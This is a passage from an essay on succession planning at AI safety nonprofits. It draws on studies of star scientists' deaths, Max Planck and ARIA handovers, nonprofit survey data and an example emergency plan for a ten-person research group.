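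| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of these authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to compete with a dominant figure. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more heavily cited stars, but by only 4% after the deaths of the others. The stars had probably not kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal.

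A star scientist's remaining collaborators may also discourage newcomers. For the more heavily cited stars, outsiders' output rose by about 19% where the collaborators had a small share of the subfield's NIH funding, and by 9% where they had a large share. The difference is only suggestive, but it is relevant because a nonprofit that survives its founder keeps the founder's collaborators together and funded.

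The study does not show that nonprofits should close. It examined the loss of a dominant person, after which the universities and most of the star's colleagues carried on. The newcomers also didn't publish more overall. They moved to the star's subject from other subjects, which presumably suffered. And they came from a very large profession, with more than 200,000 faculty members at US medical schools alone in 2015. AI safety is a tiny field by comparison, and few of its researchers could take up an agenda like ARC's.

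Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier working paper that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they declined to draw policy conclusions, partly because a dominant figure may help a young field by getting people to build on shared assumptions and methods. AI safety is still a young field. Azoulay and colleagues also found the largest growth where the star's own work had been losing momentum, so the study applies best to a founder whose agenda has already stalled.

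### Max Planck departments

The Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes mainly with German public money, builds each department around one director. When a director retires, the society closes the department and generally reopens it for a new director with a different research program, according to its *Director at Max Planck*.

The historian of science Jürgen Renn founded a department at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin in 1994 and led it until 2023. By then he had become founding director of a new institute in Jena, where he continued his research on how knowledge develops over long periods. Etienne Benson, the director of another Berlin department, ran Renn's as acting head for a final year before it closed at the end of 2024, according to the Berlin institute's *Closure of the Department "Structural Changes in Systems of Knowledge"* (2025). This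 arrangement gave the staff a year before the closure, and nobody had to take over Renn's agenda.

The Max Planck Society sometimes reconsiders a whole institute. In 2006 it closed two departments at its history institute in Göttingen and gave the institute a new name and a new subject, religious and ethnic diversity. The Society's *Expanding research on inequality and conflict* describes how, after three director posts became vacant, the Society turned the institute toward inequality, conflict and the state of democracy, and renamed it again in 2026. The vacancies gave the Society a natural time to ask whether the old subject was still the best use of the money, a question that a board skips if it immediately starts looking for a successor.

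### ARIA's fixed terms

ARIA, the British agency that hired Ammann from PIBBSS, normally appoints program directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to its article *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA argues that a deadline makes directors more decisive and quicker to cut failing projects, and that turnover brings in new ideas. But the article also advertises for new directors, and it offers no comparison with longer terms.

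ARIA's Safeguarded AI program funds tools for proving mathematically that software and other systems behave safely. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, led it for almost three years. In early 2026 he handed the program over to Ammann and became its technical adviser. Ammann had helped run it since before its launch, so she already knew the work and the researchers.

Part of the original plan was already out of date. Dalrymple had intended to fund specialized AI systems that would use the tools, but general-purpose models were improving so fast that they seemed likely to gain many of the same abilities. Shortly before applications closed in late 2025, he thought he would probably choose none of the applicants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled that he hadn't considered canceling the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

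In May 2026, Ammann set out a new plan for the whole program in *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was made partly in the hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through mathematically verified "gatekeepers", and she judged that this had become less likely to come in time. The £18 million meant for specialized systems went to the tools instead. The program's practical applications moved toward cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing contracts for building the tools did not change.

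The case supports the worry about outdated agendas, since two important assumptions had failed within about two years. But Dalrymple made the first big change himself, before he left. He seems to have needed a senior colleague who was less attached to the plan and could ask whether to stop. A nonprofit's board could ask that every year, without waiting for the founder to leave.

Max Planck and ARIA can let parts of their work end because the parent organization stays. When ARIA appointed the chief executive who started in February 2026, it announced that its mission and way of working would remain the same. If ARC closed, no parent organization would keep its office, contacts and administrative staff ready for the next researcher. Its funders could pay for a new group, but that group would have to set all of this up again.

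### If transformative AI is close

Some people think succession hardly matters because AI will soon change everything. One commenter applied this argument to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and which Oliver Habryka has run for about a decade. Responding to Habryka's *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), the commenter wrote that the site has a "bus factor" of one, meaning that it depends on a single person. The commenter thought this was probably fine because the site has to last only until AI transforms the world, and Habryka can probably keep it going until then. Another reader expected the critical period to last five years at most.

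Habryka called it "extreme hubris" to stop planning for longer periods. Habryka's median estimate was about seven years until truly transformative AI, with a substantial chance that it would take longer.

Other forecasts have moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. The idea that an organization needs to last only a few years is therefore more plausible than it was at the start of 2026.

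Even so, a short deadline doesn't remove the problem. At the illustrative 15% yearly chance of leaving used earlier, a sole leader has a 56% chance of leaving within five years and a 28% chance of leaving within two. If the organization loses a year of good work to a departure, that is a fifth of a five-year period but half of a two-year one. The lower chance of a departure and the larger share of time lost roughly cancel out.

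A short deadline also weakens the argument for letting newcomers take over, because outsiders in the life sciences needed about five years to replace the lost papers. It favors a colleague who can take charge next week over a long search or a complete rebuild. If no colleague can, it favors closing quickly so the staff can be useful elsewhere.

### The case for continuity

An established organization has working relationships that a new one would take years to build. Its staff have learned to solve problems together, and the inventors in the study by Jaravel and colleagues never fully replaced that kind of partnership. Officials and companies also know whom to call. When CAIP closed, its relationships with congressional offices lost much of their value, and any similar group would have to rebuild most of them.

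Data can be just as hard to replace. Dalrymple cited METR's measurements of AI abilities as a reason for changing his plan, and Ammann cites data from both METR and Epoch. The AI Futures Project also originally based its forecasts of automated coding on METR's measurements, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. If METR closed, someone else could test new models, but probably with different tasks and methods. The new results would then be difficult to compare with the old ones, and the data was useful to forecasters because it allowed comparisons over time.

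These advantages are worth keeping only if the organization still uses them to do worthwhile work. They can also make it too easy to continue. A charity with three years of reserves and a good reputation could continue long after its best ideas had run out, and its staff would have an understandable incentive to overlook this.

### Which answer suits which kind of work

The case for continuing automatically is weakest for theoretical research. Its results are already public, and a small group of theorists has little that a new group couldn't quickly replace. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that fields in which people work alone or in very small groups may adjust more smoothly to losing a star, though they didn't study such fields. But closing ARC in 2024 would have been a mistake, judging by what Hilton's team achieved the following year. Before appointing a successor, a board could ask whether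 anyone on the staff would choose this agenda if the founder had never proposed it, and what evidence would make that person give it up. Hilton's team had good answers, since it gave ARC a clearer test of success. If nobody has good answers, the board should probably rebuild or close the organization.

Organizations that evaluate AI models have a much stronger case for outlasting their founders. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research depends on expensive, specialized equipment, because the rules on who may use it tend to favor insiders. Unreleased models are similar, since companies let very few outsiders examine them. Evaluation also suits teams. In late 2025 METR divided its research into assessing the risk of losing control of AI, measuring what models can do, and testing how well automated systems monitor them. If one team's leader left, the others could carry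 on, and METR has already kept going after leaving the organization where it began. The main reason to close an evaluator would be a loss of impartiality, because companies and governments might keep trusting its results when they shouldn't.

Training programs can usually survive a change of leader if their mentors work elsewhere. MATS, for example, lists Ammann as a mentor for people who want to found organizations, although her main job is at ARIA. Student groups lose their leaders every few years and mostly cope. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* recommends that leaders move into an advisory role by their last semester. A program that relies on its own researchers is more fragile, as the temporary drop in CLR's summer fellowship showed. Even then, a smaller intake for a year does less damage than closing, if the field still needs the people the program trains.

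Shared infrastructure, such as a forum or an office used by many groups, is the hardest case. Closing it would hurt everyone who relies on it, but so would a bad successor. Habryka worries more about the successor. Habryka thinks ambitious people often do the most harm when they unite many others behind a good cause and then lose control of what they have built. Habryka wouldn't be surprised if LessWrong drifted from its current culture within ten years, and sometimes considers quitting.

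One reader objected that well-coordinated groups are usually harder for outsiders to capture, and that rulers throughout history have taken over divided opponents more easily. Another thought that if LessWrong depends too much on Habryka, the solution is to change how it works rather than for him to quit. Habryka partly agreed with the first objection. He would find formal membership and something like courts reassuring, because the AI safety community currently follows whoever has the most prestige and has few ways to resist a bad leader.

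Infrastructure should outlast its founder only if it has rules that would restrain a successor the founder never met. If it lacks such rules and the founder has little time to create them, dividing the project among several groups may be safer than handing all of it to one person. Some of the groups might fail, but they probably wouldn't all fail together.

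## What succession planning consists of and what the field lacks

A board can do much of the work of preparing for a change of leader before anyone plans to leave. It can decide who would take over in an emergency, make sure a second person understands each important duty, and agree on how it would choose a permanent successor. A succession plan records these decisions. Most charities don't have one, and it is hard to tell how many AI safety organizations do.

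### The emergency plan

The emergency succession plan is the easiest part to write. It takes a page or two and covers what happens if the chief executive suddenly can't work. Blue Avocado's *How to Plan and Execute an Emergency Succession*, an article for nonprofit managers, recommends naming an acting successor, defining what that person may decide and whom they report to, and finding someone to cover the successor's usual work. It is easy to forget to arrange this cover, but the acting leader of a ten-person charity already has a full-time job.

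Blue Avocado's *How to Prepare and Execute an Emergency Succession Plan* (2023) estimates that a board and staff can fill in its template in under two hours. Free templates have been available since at least 2006, when the Center for Nonprofit Advancement published its *Emergency Succession Plan*.

The plan should cover short, long and permanent absences, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What to Include in an Executive Succession Plan* advises charities. A template from the nonprofit consultancy CompassPoint counts anything over three months as long. It also lists the outsiders whom the board and the acting director should tell as soon as possible, such as foundation program officers and major donors. An organization that tests AI models would need to add its contacts at AI companies.

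Emergency plans typically cover one to three months, which is enough for an illness but probably too short for a resignation. At the Cooperative AI Foundation, more than five months passed between the application deadline and the new chief executive's first day. A board that expects to run an open search for a new leader should therefore ask its acting leader to be ready to serve for at least six months.

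### Written records and second people

The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Emergency Back-up Succession Plan for Essential Personnel and Core Functions* (2020), a longer model plan for foundations, also covers other staff. It treats payroll, technology and grants as functions that must continue no matter who is away. Under the plan, the board reviews the chief executive's emergency plan every April, which gives it a regular chance to notice that a stand-in has left.

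Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, argues that organizations undervalue "slack", or spare capacity. It warns that at many of them, losing one employee even temporarily would severely slow everyone else's work. Having a second person for each duty is useful even if nobody resigns, because people also get sick for a week or have family emergencies.

In research groups, the founder may be doing routine work that somebody else could easily learn. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, a post by someone who spent 12 years setting up operations at nonprofits in other fields, describes how the expert who leads a research organization often ends up running its operations too, which leaves less time for research that nobody else can do. The author was new to AI safety and invited corrections, but the pattern is plausible. Giving the founder's administrative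 work to someone else is probably the easiest way to reduce key-person dependence.

Relationships with funders are harder to pass on. For each funder, the founder can write down why it gave, what doubts it expressed, what the organization promised and when the grant comes up for renewal. Writing this down can also show what the founder doesn't know. Green-Lowe said he never learned what results Open Philanthropy expected from CAIP for its money. If Larsen had tried to write those down before leaving, the two of them might have noticed the gap in time to ask.

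A research record should contain the reasoning that published papers leave out, including why the group abandoned some approaches. Hilton's overview of ARC's research includes some of this reasoning, but he wrote it after Christiano had left. A safer approach would be for a founder to write the first version and a colleague to mark whatever is unclear.

### The founder's notice and next role

A notice period lets the successor start while the old leader is still there. In AI safety handovers, this period has ranged from less than four weeks at MIRI in 2015 to months of part-time help at CLR. The board then has to decide whether the founder should leave completely or take a different role.

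The Bridgespan study by Tuomala and colleagues, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is the largest source of evidence on this choice. Besides the tax data, the researchers used 538 survey responses and interviews with 49 people at 31 organizations, and they sorted the transitions into four types.

| What happened to the founder | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| Left completely, on good terms | 31% |
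| Board forced the founder out | 24% |
| Stayed in a significant role on the staff or board | 23% |
| Stayed in a light role, such as adviser or consultant | 22% |

Among organizations where the founder stayed, 75% thought the benefits justified the complications. Among those where the founder left, nearly half thought the transition would have gone better with the founder in some role. In both groups, respondents may have been judging arrangements they helped make.

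Tuomala and colleagues found a similar pattern among long-serving chief executives who weren't founders, which is relevant to someone like Clifton. But some of the charities they interviewed were far larger than most AI safety nonprofits, which have fewer people to keep a former leader and a new one from interfering with each other's work.

Another study, described in Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Table for Two*, looked at nonprofits that had kept their founder on staff under a new leader. The researchers sought out organizations where this had worked, so a board can learn from their cases how to arrange it, but not how often it fails.

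Tuomala and colleagues list four conditions for keeping a founder. The founder must be able and willing to stay involved, and must want the successor to succeed. The board must see a clear benefit, and the successor must agree to the arrangement. A founder who stays only because they have no other plans doesn't meet these conditions.

Right To Play, the children's charity whose board agreed in advance on how to settle disputes, also put the new role of its founder, Johann Koss, in writing. Under a two-year agreement that began in August 2015, the new chief executive, Kevin Frey, managed the staff, while Koss kept his relationships with funders and helped with strategy. Koss still sometimes slipped back into his old job when staff came to him with questions. After the charity moved offices, he and Frey sat next door to each other, which confused people further. The board chair advised Koss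 to come in less often, and he gave up his office.

The Drucker Institute, which applies the ideas of the management writer Peter Drucker, separated its two leaders sooner. Its founding director, Rick Wartzman, mostly worked remotely, coming in about once every six to eight weeks. He included his successor, Zach First, in conversations with donors before handing those relationships over. The institute used its reserves to pay Wartzman as an adviser for more than a year.

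A complete break is simpler. It gives the successor clear authority from the first day and lets the board consider candidates who wouldn't accept a job with the founder nearby. It makes the most sense when the founder is exhausted or the board has lost confidence in them. If the founder no longer believes in the agenda, it may also be better for them to leave after a short handover than to take a permanent role. Still, Clifton has remained at CLR, which shows that the two sides can stay on good terms.

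### A planned search: the Nuclear Threat Initiative

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear, biological and emerging technology threats, began searching for new leaders while its chief executive was still in office. NTI announced that Ernest Moniz, its chief executive and co-chair, and Joan Rohlfing, its president and chief operating officer, would step down in 2025. A board committee led by the retired admiral Michael Mullen would identify candidates and choose the new leaders.

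Rohlfing would leave in June to start a company with her son that would use AI to reduce nuclear risk. Moniz would stay until a successor arrived, then remain available to help the board and the new leaders. If the search took longer than expected, NTI would be without one of its two senior managers but would still have a chief executive.

NTI also had people who remembered an earlier handover. Its co-founder Sam Nunn had been chief executive until 2017, when Moniz, a former US energy secretary, took over, and Nunn was still co-chair. Rohlfing had been at NTI from the beginning and president since 2010, so Moniz started with an experienced colleague. The 2025 search was harder in this respect because NTI was replacing both Moniz and Rohlfing.

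Announcing a departure before choosing a successor lets the board advertise openly, as NTI did when it invited nominations from anyone. The disadvantage is that staff and funders know for a while that the leader is leaving but not who comes next. NTI could only shorten that period by starting its search promptly.

Few leaders in this field could have promised to stay until a search ended. Christiano had a government job waiting, and Clifton no longer shared CLR's priorities. NTI's approach works when a leader is healthy, still believes in the work and has no urgent reason to leave. A board can't count on that, so it still needs an emergency plan.

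The board also needs time to reach its own decision. Wartzman and First took a detailed plan to the Drucker Institute's board chair, Curt Pullen, and hoped for quick approval. Pullen slowed them down so that the board could first discuss whether this was the right time for a change. A founder and an obvious successor at a small research group might also seek quick approval, especially if its directors are used to agreeing with the founder.

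### How common plans are

Surveys suggest that between about one in eight and one in four charities have a proper plan, whereas most large companies do.

| Survey | Who answered | Share with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| BoardSource, year not given | US nonprofits | 27% have a written plan |
| Community Opportunity Alliance, 2025 | 22 state and regional associations | 23% have a written plan |
| Charity Insights Canada Project, 2026 | Canadian charities | 13% have a "well-defined" plan |
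| Society for Corporate Governance and Deloitte, 2023 | 94 public companies | 80% have an emergency plan; just over two-thirds have one for a planned departure |

The BoardSource figure appears in the Kansas City Fed's *Nonprofit Succession Toolkit*, and *Society Members Speak! CEO Succession Planning* (Morrison, 2023) reports the company results. The 23% in the Community Opportunity Alliance's *2025 Snapshot Data Sheet* (2025) represents only five organizations. The surveys also define a plan differently, which could explain small gaps between the percentages, but the gap between charities and companies is much too large to explain that way.

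BoardSource, which trains nonprofit boards, runs a national survey called Leading with Intent. The 2026 edition covers 468 US charities, according to *What is Leading with Intent?*, and its first findings concern board size, terms, committees, meetings and recruitment. BoardSource acknowledges that the sample is not random. Any chief executive or board chair could take part, and participants received a set of governance guides. People who volunteer for such a survey probably care more about governance than most, so the 27% from the earlier survey may be too high if BoardSource recruited for it in the same way.

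In Charity Insights Canada Project's *Planning for Tomorrow*, the share of Canadian charities with a well-defined succession plan stayed between 10% and 13% from 2023 to 2026, while another 21% or 22% were working on one each year. Many of them probably never finished, because the share with a plan should have risen far more if most of the charities writing one in 2023 had completed it.

The charities had practical reasons for not having a formal plan in 2026: 42% lacked the time or resources, 36% had other priorities, 31% thought they were too small to justify one, and 21% lacked the expertise. Yet 39% had changed their senior leader at least once between 2022 and 2025. A small charity's plan can be short, but it should still have one because it has fewer people who can step in without preparation.

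None of these surveys shows that written plans lead to better handovers. Charities that write plans probably have more attentive boards, which would help them through a transition anyway. Bridgespan's study compares kinds of successor and roles for the founder, so it doesn't test whether written plans help either. The main reasons to plan are that it takes little time or money and prevents obvious problems, such as a payroll that nobody has authority to approve.

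### What AI safety organizations publish

A brief web search for succession plans at AI safety organizations turns up announcements of departures and appointments, but no plans. This is weak evidence that the organizations don't have succession plans. An emergency plan may name employees and set limits on who can spend money, so a charity would normally keep it among its board papers. A more thorough search of annual reviews and job advertisements might also find one mentioned.

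Several announcements describe arrangements for a particular handover, including those from Nora Ammann at PIBBSS and Rethink Priorities, and *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*. But all of them came after someone had decided to leave or change jobs, so they give little evidence of what the organizations would have done if that person had fallen ill a year earlier.

A charity could reassure its funders without publishing anything sensitive by adding one sentence to its annual review saying that it has an emergency plan and when the board last checked it. Funders could also ask for the plan privately when a grant comes up for renewal.

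Student groups in effective altruism have unusually explicit advice on succession. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* was written for organizers who know when they will graduate and who lose roughly a quarter of their potential members every year. It advises them to train possible successors by working alongside them, write checklists for recurring events such as retreats, and meet regularly with the new leader after the handover. At Yale, the main organizer spends their entire final year in an advisory role.

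Two of the post's warnings apply equally to research nonprofits. The person most excited to lead may not be the best manager. And a group whose leaders all graduate in the same year can lose them all at once, as can a nonprofit whose senior staff are close friends who would follow the founder to a new organization. But a checklist covers more of a student organizer's job than a research director's, because the organizer's job is similar from year to year.

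### A plan for ten people

The example here is an invented research nonprofit with ten staff. The founder is both chief executive and research lead. The other staff are two senior researchers, A and B, five junior researchers, an operations manager and an assistant. The board has three directors besides the founder, and four funders provide nearly all the money.

The board decides that if the founder is suddenly away, the operations manager will run the organization and A will lead the research. This avoids having to find one person who can do both.

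| Duty | Who does it now | Who would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Managing staff and spending | Founder | Operations manager, within the approved budget |
| Signing grant agreements | Founder | Operations manager; the board chair also signs those above $100,000 |
| Approving payroll | Operations manager | Board treasurer, with the assistant preparing the payments |
| Supervising A and B | Founder | A director who knows the research |
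| Supervising junior researchers 1 and 2 | Founder | A |
| Supervising junior researcher 3 | A | B |
| Supervising junior researchers 4 and 5 | B | A |
| Speaking to funders | Founder | Operations manager about money, A about research |
| Choosing new projects | Founder | Nobody for three months; A then proposes projects to the board |

The staff could write this plan in a week without stopping their other work. The hours below are rough estimates, except for the two-hour meeting, which is based on Blue Avocado's figure.

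| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| The founder, the operations manager, A and B choose stand-ins with the board in a two-hour meeting | 8 |
| The operations manager arranges access to bank accounts and grant systems | 6 |
| All ten staff spend two hours listing tasks that only they can do, with instructions | 20 |
| The founder writes a page about each funder, then discusses them with the operations manager and A for an hour | 7 |
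| A and B interview the founder about the research agenda for six hours, and A writes up the answers | 22 |
| Each junior researcher meets their stand-in supervisor for half an hour | 5 |
| **Total** | **68** |

Succession planning would take about 68 paid hours, or 17% of the 400 hours that ten people work in a week. At an assumed $75 an hour, it would cost $5,100. The three outside directors would also contribute a total of six unpaid hours. The founder would spend about 15 hours on it, or almost two working days.

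Keeping the plan usable takes more time than writing it. Suppose the operations manager and A join a one-hour call with each funder every quarter (32 hours a year), the junior researchers meet their stand-in supervisors for half an hour a month (60 hours), and the four senior staff review the plan once a year (8 hours). That is 100 hours a year. With the 15% yearly chance of departure used earlier, the upkeep is worthwhile if it saves at least 667 hours of work when the founder leaves (100 ÷ 0.15), or about eight days for each of the ten staff. The preparation also helps when someone is ill, so the true threshold is lower.

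A board that finds this too much work can start with the first two tasks. They take 14 hours and prevent the most immediate problems, which are that nobody knows who is in charge and nobody can pay the staff.

### What a document can't hand over

The last row of the duties table is the weakest part of the plan. A can approve an experiment right away, but being named as the stand-in doesn't give A the founder's judgment about which problem to work on next, and the three-month pause only delays the need for that judgment.

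Interviews with the founder help, but they can't capture everything the founder knows. At ARC, for instance, even a careful writer could have recorded only examples of what the researchers meant by a "mechanistic" method. According to the student groups' post, even in organizers' much simpler work, some of what they learn comes from experience and isn't worth trying to explain.

Standard advice about when boards should prepare for a founder's departure also fits small AI safety nonprofits poorly. Tuomala and colleagues found that founders are most likely to leave around the tenth year and after the twenty-fifth, and they advise boards to be especially active before those dates. But Christiano left ARC after three years, and Larsen left CAIP after about one.

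Training an internal successor can take years. BELL, an education charity in the Bridgespan study, prepared Tiffany Cooper Gueye for the top job with progressively harder assignments, a promotion to chief operating officer of field operations, and regular contact with the board and funders. A ten-person nonprofit has few senior posts, and promoting its best researcher into management could damage the research it is trying to protect.

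The nearest equivalent for a research group is practice at choosing problems. The founder could let A select one project a year, explain the choice to the board and decide when to stop, even if the founder would have picked something else. This would give the board some evidence of A's judgment before the founder leaves. The board could also ask the founder to take a month off without answering messages. If the staff postpone every difficult research decision until the founder returns, A isn't ready to take over the agenda.
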